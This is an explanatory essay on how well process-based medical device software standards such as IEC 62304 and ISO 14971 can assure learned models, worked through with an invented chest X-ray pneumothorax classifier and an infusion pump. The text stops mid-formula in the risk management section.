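# Can process-based software safety standards assure learned models in medical devices?

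## What do medical software standards require, and how is that meant to make software safe?

Medical device software helps to diagnose, monitor or treat patients, either inside a machine or as a standalone product. *Health software* (2019), a draft standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) later withdrew, gives the examples of the program inside an infusion pump and an application that reviews MRI images. Regulators want evidence that such software is safe enough before a manufacturer sells it. Much of the evidence they get is about how developers made the software: the requirements they wrote, the reviews and tests they carried out, and how they handle changes. Process-based assurance means inferring that software is safe enough from evidence that its developers followed a prescribed, documented process.

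The practice was developed for programs that people write line by line. Many newer devices contain a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, and it is unclear how far records of a process can show that such a model is safe. The answer depends on what the standards require of ordinary software and why people think those requirements make it safe.

### How the main documents fit together

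ISO 13485, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets requirements for a company's quality management system, meaning the procedures by which the company plans, approves, records and corrects its work. Clause 7.3 covers design. The standard now has legal force in the United States because the *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), issued by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices there, incorporates it by reference. The regulation took effect on 2 February 2026.

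ISO 14971, the risk management standard, requires manufacturers to list the ways a device could hurt someone, estimate the risk of each, and add controls until the remaining risk is acceptable by criteria they wrote down beforehand.

IEC 62304 covers the software itself, from the first plan to the last update. The consolidated text now in force is IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). A second edition is in draft and may not appear until 2029, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation. IEC 62304 assumes that the manufacturer already runs the quality management and risk management systems covered by the other two standards, and it adds the steps particular to software. Firms can choose their own organisation, document formats and development model. An auditor checks compliance by inspecting the required documents and assessing whether the firm carried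 out the required tasks.

The fourth document, FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), lists which of the resulting records a manufacturer should send to the regulator. These include the risk management file, the software requirements, diagrams of the architecture, test reports, a version history and a list of known bugs the firm has decided not to fix. The guidance is not binding and contains no advice on how to write software. To document its development and maintenance practices, a firm can simply declare that it conforms to the relevant clauses of IEC 62304.

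FDA distinguishes verification from validation. Verification is checking that work meets its specification, for example that a design implements every written requirement. A full specification states in writing what the software must do for every input in a defined range. Validation is checking that the finished device meets users' needs and its intended use, under real or simulated conditions. If a hospital needs a pump that delivers no more than 10 milligrams an hour, but somebody writes 100 into the requirements, the pump can pass verification and still be dangerous. IEC 62304 covers verification of the software but leaves validation and final release of the device to other standards, even when the device consists entirely of software.

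### The steps of IEC 62304

The amount of work the standard requires depends on the software's safety class, which the manufacturer assigns based on the worst case. The key term is "hazardous situation", which means circumstances in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard.

- **Class A**: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or any risk it contributes to is acceptable once controls outside the software are taken into account.
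- **Class B**: the risk is unacceptable even with those outside controls, but the possible harm falls short of serious injury.
- **Class C**: the risk is unacceptable even with those outside controls, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

Outside controls can be hardware, a separate software system or a clinical procedure. A manufacturer may add one and then give its software a lower safety class. FDA instead uses two levels of documentation, Basic and Enhanced, and asks for Enhanced wherever a software flaw could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. It judges that risk before considering any controls. A pump with a reliable mechanical flow limiter could therefore have class A software under IEC 62304 and still need Enhanced documentation in the United States.

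The firm must first write a software development plan and keep it up to date. The plan covers the tasks, the documents they will produce, and how the firm will handle verification, risk management and version control. For classes B and C, the plan must also include a procedure for identifying the kinds of defect that the chosen programming technology tends to introduce, and for documenting evidence that they do not cause unacceptable risk.

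**Requirements analysis** produces the software requirements specification. People will later judge the program against this document, so it has to state concretely the inputs and outputs, functions, alarms, behaviour when the network fails, and, in FDA's description, all the ranges, limits and default values that the software will accept. It also includes safety measures from the risk analysis as requirements. Reviewers then check that the requirements are complete, consistent and testable.

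In **architectural design**, developers divide the program into parts and record how the parts exchange data. For Class C software, they must also identify any parts that need to be kept separate for safety and state how the separation works. The standard's example is running those parts on different processors.

**Detailed design** goes down to the software unit, a piece that the manufacturer chooses not to divide further. Classes B and C require the division into units. Only class C requires a written design for each unit and interface, detailed enough for a programmer to implement correctly. FDA wants the equivalent document to leave programmers with "minimal ad hoc design decisions", and asks to see it at the Enhanced level.

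Programmers then write the code. For **unit verification**, required for classes B and C, the firm sets up methods for checking each unit by testing, reading the code, or both. During **integration**, also for B and C, the firm confirms that the units were combined as planned, keeps the evidence, and tests how they work together.

**System testing** has been required for every class since the 2015 amendment, which ended the exemption for class A software. The manufacturer must confirm that a test or another check covers each requirement, that a record links the two, and that the results meet the pass criteria. Each test record lists the procedure and expected result, the outcome, any anomalies, the software version, the equipment and tools, the date and the person responsible. This detail is meant to let somebody else repeat the test.

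At release, the firm confirms that verification is complete, lists the remaining anomalies and archives the software. FDA asks for a risk-based reason for leaving each anomaly unfixed.

**Maintenance** begins once the product is in use, and IEC treats it as just as important as development because many incidents in the field come from service work and unsuitable updates. The firm keeps a maintenance plan, analyses problem reports, and repeats the development steps from architecture to release for each modification. **Change control** applies throughout. It starts with a written change request that specifies the change, and it depends on every item of software and documentation having an identified version. After a change, FDA expects a regression analysis, which is a written assessment of what else the change could have affected and therefore which earlier tests to run again.

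### From records to safety

The plans and test reports that medical software standards require are meant to prevent or catch mistakes. Software usually fails because somebody made a mistake earlier, in a requirement, a design, a line of code or an update, and not because it wore out. Nobody can count the mistakes that remain in a program, and FDA acknowledges that the probability of a software failure is often hard to estimate. Where a worst-case assumption is appropriate, it advises manufacturers to set that probability to 1, which means assuming the failure will happen. Severity is easier to judge, so the effort required depends mainly on how severe the harm could be.

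The reasoning is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Each step gives people a chance to prevent or catch a mistake, and software that could kill must go through more steps. IEC's *Medical device software* (2014), a technical report on the processes of IEC 62304, comes close to saying this. It states that a device needs well-designed software that causes no unacceptable risks, and that following internationally approved development practices "provides one way of achieving this". This modest claim rests on engineering judgement, not a measured failure rate, and separate evidence is needed to show whether devices made this way harm fewer patients.

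The order of the work also matters. FDA warns that design records written long after the design work could raise doubts about whether a developer controls its design process. A specification written from finished code will always match the code, so the match is not evidence that the code is correct.

An infusion pump shows the reasoning at its strongest. Imagine a pump that delivers morphine, with a limit of 10 milligrams an hour stored in the hospital's list of drugs. A nurse who means to enter 5 enters 50. FDA suggests giving each record a number so that a reviewer can follow a hazard all the way to the tests. With invented numbers and contents, the chain for this hazard might look like this:

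| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard, HAZ-07 | Morphine overdose. Hazardous situation: a patient is connected to a pump running at ten times the intended rate. Possible harm: breathing stops. |
| Requirement, SRS-31 | The pump shall refuse any rate above the stored limit for the selected drug, and shall not start if it finds no limit. |
| Design, SDS-31 | One function receives the entered rate and the stored limit and returns "accept" or "reject". The motor starts only on "accept". |
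| Code | The function compares the two numbers. It rejects the rate if it is larger than the limit or if the limit is missing. |
| Unit test, UT-31 | With a limit of 10: accept 9.9, accept 10.0, reject 10.1. With no limit: reject 5.0. |
| Integration test, INT-12 | A rate of 50 arrives from the keypad. The motor controller receives no start command. |
| System test, SYS-09 | On a complete pump, the tester selects morphine, enters 50 and presses start. A warning appears and nothing flows. |

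The standards call these recorded links traceability. A reviewer can follow them from hazards down to tests to check that every hazard has a control and every control has a test. The reviewer can also trace back up from the code, find any code that isn't linked to a requirement, and ask what it is for. If a programmer later rewrites the comparison, the links also show which tests to repeat.

The unit tests try four of the thousands of cases a nurse could enter. They are still convincing, because the requirement defines the right answer for every rate and the code is short enough to read. A reviewer can see that 10.1, 50 and 900 all take the same path through the program, so the test at 10.1 also covers the other two. The chain cannot catch mistakes made before it starts, such as a hazard that nobody thought of or a stored limit that is wrong. Validation, such as having nurses use the pump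 in a mock ward, is meant to find some of these.

### A learned model, and the example device

A learned model's behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers collect examples with known answers, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and choose a general mathematical form, today usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model an image, compares its output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The developers use a second group of images to choose between versions of the model and tune its settings. Then they fix the parameters and measure the finished model's performance on a test set of labelled cases kept apart from training. Ordinary code loads the image,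 calls the model and displays the answer, and people can specify and review that code in the usual way.

In its 2023 guidance, FDA asks manufacturers of devices with learned models for four additional things. They must describe the methods used, the model's data and where it came from, the steps taken against bias and other limitations, and how users will be told about the model's development and performance. The rest of the documentation list is the same for a learned model as for the pump. Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras (2023), in *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance*, an FDA webinar, reported that commenters on the draft had noticed how few recommendations it contained for machine learning.

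The running example is an invented device that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Severe cases can kill within hours. The device's model gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the software flags the image and moves it to the top of the radiologist's reading list.

The manufacturer has set an acceptance criterion for the model, a result that it must reach in testing and that the firm fixed before running the test. The criterion concerns sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the device correctly flags:

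sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

A true positive is an X-ray with a collapsed lung that the device flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. The sensitivity calculation excludes X-rays of patients without the condition, so a device that flagged every image would score 100%. A manufacturer would therefore also set a minimum specificity, which is the share of patients without the condition whom the device leaves unflagged.

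A model can score well on a small sample of patients by luck, so the criterion applies to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. This range is calculated by a method that would include the true sensitivity in about 95 of 100 repeated tests, each with new patients from the same population. For the example device, the lower bound must be at least 85%. If the model flags 90 of 100 collapsed lungs, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the lower bound is about 83% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, so the model fails. If it flags 270 of 300, its measured sensitivity is still 90%, but the lower bound is about 86%, so it passes.

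## Which requirements fail when the software is a learned model?

Before training begins, the manufacturer of the X-ray device can specify the intended use, the image formats the software accepts, how quickly a result must appear and the sensitivity the model must reach. These requirements do not determine whether the software should flag a particular X-ray. Only some steps of IEC 62304 depend on that information.

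### Two meanings of "specification"

When people say that a learned model has no specification, they rarely mean that it has no written requirements. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines the safety standard for car electronics and software. It points out that engineers can write complete high-level requirements for a learned component, such as "identify pedestrians", and trace them to hazards. The X-ray device's sensitivity target is a requirement of this kind, describing how the model must perform over a whole population of patients.

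In the strict sense, a specification must be complete, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) defines as allowing exactly one output for each legal input. The infusion pump's requirement sets the output for every rate a nurse could enter, but a sensitivity target does not set the output for each X-ray. Two models could both pass the test by flagging 270 of its 300 collapsed lungs, yet each miss a different 30 and so disagree about 60 patients.

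The missing rule would be hard to write. Textbooks teach students to look for the edge of the lung as a thin white line with no blood vessels visible beyond it. However, a fold of skin can produce a similar line, and when a patient lies flat, the air may collect at the front of the chest, where no line shows. Somebody would also have to define words such as "line" and "vessel" in terms of pixels, a difficulty Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. Their example defines a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head, each of which is as hard to define in pixels as the pedestrian.

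Salay and colleagues suggest that tasks like this may be "inherently unspecifiable", and cite psychological evidence that people learn such categories partly from examples. They would therefore relax the demand for a complete specification, but only where a task needs perception. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki turned this into a proposed requirement that a firm first assess whether ordinary programming would do, and use it if so. Ordinary programming would do for "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", because radar or laser sensors and signal processing can handle it, but not for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". The missing rule is therefore usually not a sign of careless work, since the X-ray manufacturer would have little reason to train a network if it could write the rule.

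Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) broaden the term "specification" further, arguing that it must now cover the data and the learning process too. Their review, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, covers 217 papers on certifying learned systems, mostly for transport. A firm can specify the data and the learning process. For example, it can require X-rays from six hospitals, each labelled by two radiologists, and check that it got them. Such requirements are useful, but they control how the model is developed and don't specify what it should do with the next image.

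### What still works

A learned model is hard to exclude from a software standard, although it isn't obvious that such a standard applies to a file of parameters. European guidance defines software as instructions that process input data and create output data, which seems to describe the program that runs the model better than the model itself. The Johner Institute argues for treating the model and the library that executes it together as software, since it makes no difference to the result whether it came from explicit instructions or from instructions plus parameters. IEC 62304's definition of a software item, which Cybermed reproduces in a guide to design documents, also includes "control data" alongside code.

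The ordinary code around the model raises no such doubt, because a requirement such as "Flag the image if the score is above 0.6" specifies the correct output for every possible score.

The library function that computes the score also has a complete specification, the mathematics of the network. Oliver Haase, who runs the Johner Institute's seminar on AI in medical devices, says that a manufacturer should check whether this function returns the mathematically expected output for the given parameters. He advises against using labelled images for this check, because the calculation can be right when the diagnosis is wrong. Even small models have too many input combinations to test them all. Thirty inputs with seven possible values each give more than 10²⁵ combinations, so he recommends testing a selection. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists possible causes of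 error: weights that the target computer represents incorrectly, reduced arithmetic precision and too little memory.

The code that prepares the data and trains the model is just as testable, but it usually falls outside IEC 62304 because it never becomes part of the device. Haase places it under ISO 13485, which requires firms to validate the tools they use. For data preparation, he suggests normal software tests, such as checks for missing values and format conversions. For training, the firm has to show that the library found the best parameters for the chosen type of model, settings and data. This does not show that the finished model gives correct diagnoses.

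Haase compares a training library to a code generator, a tool that turns a high-level description into a program. The comparison is fair for the tool but misleading for its input. A code generator translates a description that a person wrote and a colleague can review, whereas a training library receives labelled images. A firm can validate the library thoroughly and still not know whether the model learned the right thing from those images.

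This division leaves the work that determines the device's behaviour outside the main software standard. In *Challenges at the Intersection of Medical Device Software and Machine Learning*, NSF, a consulting and certification organisation, objects that manufacturers must invent their own procedures and reviewers have no standard set of documents to request. NSF also notes that device firms often experiment informally and write the specification only once a prototype works. A reviewer can still understand the final product if it is ordinary software, but small choices in a model's data or settings may matter and leave no readable trace. NSF therefore wants firms to record the datasets, the alternatives they tried and their reasons for the final choice.

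Version control carries over well to learned models. IEC defines a configuration item as an entity that is uniquely identifiable at a given reference point, and a parameter file fits that definition. Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021) add in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* that firms also need to keep versions of the training data and experiments. If the data are too large to store this way, they suggest storing the code that processes the data and a description of the data's origin and ranges.

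One planning clause, which covers defects that the chosen technology tends to introduce, may even be more useful for a model than for the pump, because machine learning tends to introduce many. Salay and Czarnecki mention training images from a camera that points in a different direction from the one on the finished vehicle. The X-ray equivalent might be training images that all come from one make of machine.

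### What a firm can complete without learning much

If the manufacturer has put the X-ray software in class C, every requirement of the standard applies, including a detailed design of each unit. According to LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, this design specifies the algorithms, data representations and interfaces, and somebody has to evaluate it before the step is complete.

The manufacturer can write such a document for a neural network, giving the number and type of layers, how they connect and what each one calculates. A programmer could build the network from it without making any design decisions. But the same document would also fit a network that recognises dogs, or one with random parameters. The pump's detailed design shows why its software rejects an excessive rate, whereas an explanation of the network's behaviour would have to be in the parameters, which the design does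 not specify.

Dividing the network into smaller units does not help much. Salay and colleagues describe its layers as closer to a "generic execution layer", because training supplies the function. Researchers may find parts of a trained network that do distinct jobs, but those parts emerged during training and can change arbitrarily when the manufacturer retrains the network on slightly different data. The manufacturer also does not have to look for them. IEC 62304 lets the manufacturer decide where to stop dividing, so a network with millions of parameters can count as one unit. The car standard is stricter because it calls for limits on component size.

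Unit acceptance criteria have a similar problem. Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62304?*, a vendor's guide, notes that class C adds such criteria to unit verification. The manufacturer could require the network to return a number between 0 and 1 for every valid image within two seconds, but a network with random parameters could pass. The manufacturer could instead use the sensitivity target as the unit's criterion, but then the unit test and the system test would measure the same thing, and the unit test would add a second record but little evidence.

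The reviewer also cannot reason from a few tests to many cases, as was possible with the pump's short comparison function. In a typical image network, every X-ray goes through the same calculations, so a single image may execute every line of code, which makes full code coverage almost meaningless. Salay and Czarnecki cite replacement measures of how many of a network's neurons a set of tests activates. These can show that the tests left part of the network idle, but an active neuron can still contribute to a wrong answer.

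Review requirements are also hard to meet for a learned model. A reviewer can confirm that the parameter file is the right version and size, but can't approve or reject the parameters themselves, because no single parameter is correct or incorrect on its own. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) went through the main activities in industrial safety standards and found review to be a weak point at both unit and integration level. They write that if developers skip the examination of the internals, it is doubtful that system tests and validation alone can ensure sufficient quality.

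All of this can still look complete in an audit. OpenRegulatory, which publishes document templates for device firms, has a template that contains "the specification of our machine learning (algorithm) model" and its testing strategy. The template lists the clauses it addresses, including those in IEC 62304 on requirements analysis and architectural design. Such a document helps organise the evidence, but it uses "specification" in the broad sense, and an auditor who ticks off the clause might read the word in the strict sense.

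### Tracing a hazard into the model

For the pump, a chain of records connected a hazard to the lines of code that prevent it. Here is what the X-ray manufacturer could write, again with invented contents:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard, HAZ-03 | Late treatment of a collapsed lung. Hazardous situation: the X-ray of a severely ill patient waits at the bottom of the reading list. Possible harm: death. |
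| Requirement, SRS-12 | The software shall flag X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The lower bound for sensitivity shall be at least 85%. |
| Design, SDS-12 | A network with 50 layers turns the image into a score. A separate function compares the score with the threshold. |
| Code | About 24 million parameters, the library that runs the network, and the comparison function. |
| Unit test, UT-12 | Comparison function, threshold 0.6: flag 0.61, leave 0.59. Network: returns a score between 0 and 1. |
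| System test, SYS-04 | The software flags 270 of 300 collapsed lungs. Lower bound about 86%: pass. |

The traceability links between requirements and software exist on paper, but a reviewer can follow them only as far as the network, because nobody can identify which parameters detect a collapsed lung or which of those fail on a patient lying flat. Tracing from the parameters back to the requirements is no easier, because every parameter is loosely linked to the same requirement.

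Risk management has the same problem. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that they have implemented each risk control and that it works. NSF warns that, without good records of model development, they cannot show how and where they implemented a control. Better records only partly solve this. If a manufacturer finds that the model misses patients who were lying flat, adds 2,000 images of such patients and retrains, the records can show when and why it added them, and a new test can show whether sensitivity improved. Neither shows what changed inside the model or whether the change made it worse for other patients. A control in ordinary code, such as a check that reads the file's label and rejects images of the wrong body part, remains fully traceable.

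The missing links also make problems harder to fix. Morikawa and Matsubara say engineers struggle to find the root cause of a wrong output and cannot work out the effects of retraining in any detail. The firm must therefore revalidate the whole system after each retraining, whereas it could use the pump's links to find the few tests to repeat.

Their more basic point is that process-based assurance relies on an inference that fails for learned models. Ordinary software works as designed, so a reliable process can make its behaviour reliable. A learned model generalises from a finite set of examples, so its output can be wrong even if everyone followed a reliable process in designing and implementing it. That seems right, but much of the X-ray device is still ordinary software, and mistakes there can also harm patients. For IEC 62304, Tambon and colleagues therefore go too far when they write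 that the change makes most existing standards "not applicable" to such systems.

### Pre-trained networks

Many manufacturers download a network that somebody else trained, often on everyday photographs, and adapt it to medical images. The early layers already respond to edges and simple shapes. The manufacturer replaces the last layer, which does the classifying, and may retrain some or all of the others. The Johner Institute says the number of layers to retrain depends on how much data the manufacturer has and how similar the medical images are to the original training images.

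IEC 62304 has a category called "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP). IntuitionLabs (2025) summarises the definition as software that was not developed for use in the medical device, or that lacks adequate development records. Operating systems and public code libraries are common examples. The category lets a process standard accept a component without evidence of the process that produced it.

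The manufacturer has other duties instead, which Stirbu and colleagues go through clause by clause. It must plan how to integrate and test the component and manage its risks. It must specify what the component has to do, how well, and what hardware and other support it needs. It must check the anomalies the maintainer publishes for any that could affect safety, and reassess the risk when the component changes. It must also keep a register of all such components.

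They argue that third-party models count as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), whether the device includes the model as a library, calls it as an online service or loads it as data. They would also ask the supplier to document the input data, the algorithm's design and its outputs. The Johner Institute agrees that the unmodified part of a pre-trained model is SOUP. It has seen manufacturers use such models without mentioning it, and sometimes without validating them. It considers both a failure to comply with IEC 62304.

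The duties are hard to apply to a neural network. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns a picture into 2,048 numbers, from which its last layer calculates the answer. The X-ray manufacturer can specify that the network must produce 2,048 numbers, but not which numbers would be right for a given X-ray. Checking published anomalies is awkward for the same reason. A library's bug list records departures from documented behaviour, but a set of weights has no documented behaviour beyond an average score, so it is unclear what an entry would look like. If the manufacturer retrains every layer, no unmodified part remains to put in the register, though the result still depends on what the original developer did.

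Practitioners disagree about how to classify these models. This matters because a firm will carry out the duties for SOUP (software of unknown provenance) only if it recognises that it has a SOUP component. *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* (St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz of 44 people at a medical device cybersecurity conference in Boston in October 2025. Thirty per cent said they used pre-trained models in device development, and 9% did not know. When asked how to classify such a model, 34% chose SOUP and 43% chose "AI component". The sample was small and specialised in security, so these percentages are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

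St John Lynch and colleagues call pre-trained models "a special kind of SOUP" and want specific guidance on them. They say the standards that European and international bodies were then preparing did not include any. China has had a standard on pre-trained models in medical devices since 2024. In the United States, public records may not show whether a device uses a pre-trained model. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, by the consultancy Innolitics, discusses two devices, one for rib fractures and one for tears in the aorta, that the trade press linked to a large pre-trained model. The FDA records for both describe only a "deep learning algorithm" trained on labelled images.

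### How much of a standard survives: Salay and Czarnecki's scores

The most systematic attempt to measure the damage comes from cars. Salay and Czarnecki assessed every software requirement in ISO 26262, whose software part lists 83 methods, including inspection, fault injection and several ways to choose test cases. For each of four risk levels, the standard marks a method as highly recommended, recommended or neither. Salay and Czarnecki gave these marks weights of 2, 1 and 0, and asked which methods a developer could still use under a given condition:

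score = total weight of the methods that still apply ÷ total weight of all the methods

Imagine a standard with only three methods: inspection (weight 2), static code analysis (2) and formal proof (1). If only formal proof still applied, the score would be 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20. Salay and Czarnecki calculated a score for each risk level and averaged the four, which hardly differed. They did this separately for "verification", by which they mean examining a design or its code, and for testing, which means running the software. (In IEC 62304, testing is one way to verify.)

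| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot read the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The missing specification and the unreadable implementation are separate obstacles. Without a specification, about half of the testing methods and about half of the verification methods cannot be used. Testers can still run the software, but they have no written basis for choosing cases or judging the results. If there is a specification but nobody can read the implementation, almost all of the testing methods still work, because a tester needs only the inputs and outputs, but about three quarters of the verification methods are lost. Solving either problem would therefore leave the other in place. For example, a perfect written rule for identifying a collapsed lung would not make the network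 readable.

The X-ray model has neither a specification nor a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for this case, but their scores for software that lacks only one of the two set an upper limit, because any method that works with neither must also work when one is available. The X-ray model could therefore score no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These percentages count methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. They don't measure safety or how many faults each method finds, and they depend on two people's judgement of which methods "apply". The 2017 study by Salay and colleagues gives a similar impression with a simpler count. It sorted the 34 methods for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to learned components at all. One of these was the rule against using a variable name for two purposes,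 which has no counterpart in a network.

The figures do not carry over to medical devices either, because IEC 62304 has no list of methods to count. It prescribes tasks, and IEC says that firms have flexibility in the methods they use to perform them. A car manufacturer that cannot inspect a network has to account for not using a highly recommended method, whereas a device manufacturer required to verify a unit can choose testing instead. This makes IEC 62304 easier to satisfy with a learned model, but it also makes the loss of inspection harder to notice, because the manufacturer does not have to record that it considered inspection and found it impossible.

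### Can examples stand in for the rule?

The manufacturer does have thousands of X-rays labelled with the right answer, which resemble a specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, which covers a potentially infinite set of cases, including ones nobody has seen. Nothing guarantees that the cases in a training set represent the rest. Dangerous cases are often rare, so the set may hold few of them. A model can also pick up incidental details of the training images, and conditions in use can drift away from those in which the data was collected.

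They add that training is not verification. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels, so a good match on those same images is expected. This is circular in the same way as checking code against a specification written from that code. Testing on images kept out of training avoids the circularity, although how much such a test can show is a separate question.

One reply is that this standard is stricter than the one applied to doctors. Radiologists cannot write down a complete rule for identifying a collapsed lung either, so if lacking one disqualified the model, it would seem to disqualify them too. Yet hospitals let radiologists read X-rays after they have learned from examples under supervision.

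The reply refutes the view that a device without a complete specification can never be acceptable. Salay and colleagues also reject that view, for much the same reason. But the reply does not show that process-based assurance works for a learned model. Hospitals trust radiologists because of evidence of competence, which comes from examinations, supervised practice and a record of past work, not from checking their training against a specification of every correct reading. A radiologist can also discuss a doubtful image with a colleague and explain what she saw. The comparison is a reason to look for other evidence about the model, but it does not make the steps of IEC 62304 any more meaningful.

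### Can people review a trained network?

A readable model would make up for part of the missing specification. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a person reviewing a readable pedestrian detector could spot "bad logic" without a specification, because everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like. Radiologists could do the same for a readable X-ray model.

A model's readability depends partly on its type. A small decision tree that uses a patient's age, pulse and oxygen level is a series of yes-or-no questions, and a doctor can read all of them. Salay and Czarnecki would require firms to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the task, and to justify anything less readable. This requirement could help with devices that work from a few measurements. For images, developers generally use neural networks, which they need some way to explain after training.

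The most common explanations cover one output at a time. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the score. It can reveal an important flaw, such as reliance on the hospital's label in the corner, but if it highlights the edge of the lung, the manufacturer learns only that the model used a sensible region on that image. Code review offers more, because a reviewer who reads the pump's comparison function knows what it will do with rates that nobody has tried.

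Other methods approximate the whole network with a readable model, such as a decision tree. The reviewer then examines the tree while the device runs the network, and the two may differ on the unusual cases that matter. Salay and Czarnecki also warn about systems that learn to produce human-like justifications. These justifications may be easy to follow, but they do not reflect how the model reached its answer, so they cannot support a safety claim.

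Morikawa and Matsubara assessed how well four explanation techniques support the activities that safety standards require. None fully supported any activity. LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to a particular output, gave partial support for examining the model's internals and none for writing requirements or checking the model against them. CORELS, which learns a list of if-then rules, gave partial support for all three. They thought combining techniques might do better, but the tools to check such a rule list reliably against a network did not exist.

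That assessment dates from 2020, and interpretability research has advanced since, but more recent writing on medical devices is still cautious. St John Lynch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that full transparency and interpretability of a pre-trained model's architecture may not be achievable. When a supplier's information is missing, they recommend working around the gap by testing for the worst case. This is informed opinion without an experiment to support it, so it does not show that newer methods must fail. A manufacturer that wanted to replace code review with a newer interpretability method would need to show that reviewers could use it to predict the model's mistakes on new X-rays, including kinds of image that the tests had left out.

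## Can risk management work when a wrong output is not a fault?

When the X-ray model misses a collapsed lung, it is usually working as built. The code ran correctly, the parameters are the ones the manufacturer approved, and a model with 90% sensitivity will miss about one such patient in ten. IEC 62304 offers little help with these errors, because under it manufacturers check software against its requirements, and no requirement gave the right output for that X-ray. ISO 14971, the risk management standard, starts from injury to the patient, so it covers a missed collapsed lung whether or not the software has a defect.

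### From hazard to harm

SIST's *Medical devices* (2020), the Slovenian edition of ISO 14971, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024), which turns the standard's concepts into a machine-readable format, describes how a hazard leads through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation, which results in harm.

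The X-ray device's first hazard was delay, because an urgent image could wait at the bottom of the reading list. A second hazard is false reassurance, which occurs when the model gives a low score to an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung and the radiologist, seeing no flag, reads the image quickly and misses the condition too. The hazardous situation is a patient who goes home untreated, and the possible harm is death. IEC explicitly includes such indirect routes to harm, in which software gives misleading information that could lead to inappropriate treatment.

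The manufacturer then works through these steps:

1. **Risk analysis.** It describes the intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, lists hazards and hazardous situations, and estimates each risk. Risk means the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm.
2. **Risk evaluation.** It compares each estimate with criteria for acceptable risk. The standard requires objective criteria but does not set the levels, so the manufacturer chooses them.
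3. **Risk control.** It reduces unacceptable risks, preferably through safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. It verifies that each control is in place and works, and checks whether the control creates new risks.
4. **Residual risk.** It evaluates what remains after control, first for each risk and then for the device as a whole, and weighs this against the benefits where necessary.
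5. **Monitoring.** After release, it collects information from production and use, and acts if the old estimates turn out to be wrong.

The team can do all of this without a rule for recognising a collapsed lung, as long as it knows that missing one is dangerous and can tell afterwards whether the model missed it. ISO 14971 also covers devices that are working normally. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* contrasts this with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a common engineering method that lists the ways parts can fail and covers only fault conditions. A manufacturer may use FMEA as one tool, but it does not satisfy the standard on its own.

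Some writers would still call the model's errors faults. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) classes biased datasets and fragile models as systematic errors, akin to software bugs, because they come from an imperfect design process. That fits cases where somebody made a mistake that the firm can correct, such as taking all the training images from one make of machine. But a model trained on excellent data will also miss some patients, and there may be no mistake to find. The textbook *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* more usefully distinguishes a fault, which is an anomalous condition in a part, from a failure, which is the inability to achieve a purpose and can happen with no faults. Under ISO 14971 the firm can count the harm from each miss without first deciding whether a fault caused it.

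The standard's advantage shrinks when the team has to list the sequences of events. Engineers can work out many of the pump's sequences from its design, but they have to guess which patients the X-ray model will fail on, and a weakness that nobody suspects never enters the risk file. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* lists among its open problems how developers can identify all the possible events, "not only failures", and estimate the probability and harm of each. It also includes the question of how to translate performance on a dataset into performance in operation.

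### Why IEC 62304 assumes that software will fail

For hazards that could arise when software does not behave according to its specification, the first edition of IEC 62304, from 2006, required that "the probability of such a malfunction shall be assumed to be 100%". The Johner Institute traces this rule to a disagreement among experts, acknowledged in the standard, about how to determine the probability of software failure with traditional statistics. A bug produces the same error whenever the triggering input arrives, and nobody knows how often that will be. Without a fixed assumption, a manufacturer could declare a fatal bug to be a one-in-a-million event and give the software a low safety class.

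The 2015 text keeps the assumption, now written as a probability of 1, but clarifies that it applies only when a manufacturer assigns the safety class. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the working group's discussions, says this limit was intended from the start. According to the Johner Institute, many manufacturers still overlook it. The institute criticises a later draft of the standard for keeping the sentence that states the assumption.

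The assumption also concerns the failure of the software and not the harm to the patient. Medical Device HQ calls it a misunderstanding to set the probability of harm at 100% just because a device contains software. The usual method splits that probability in two:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

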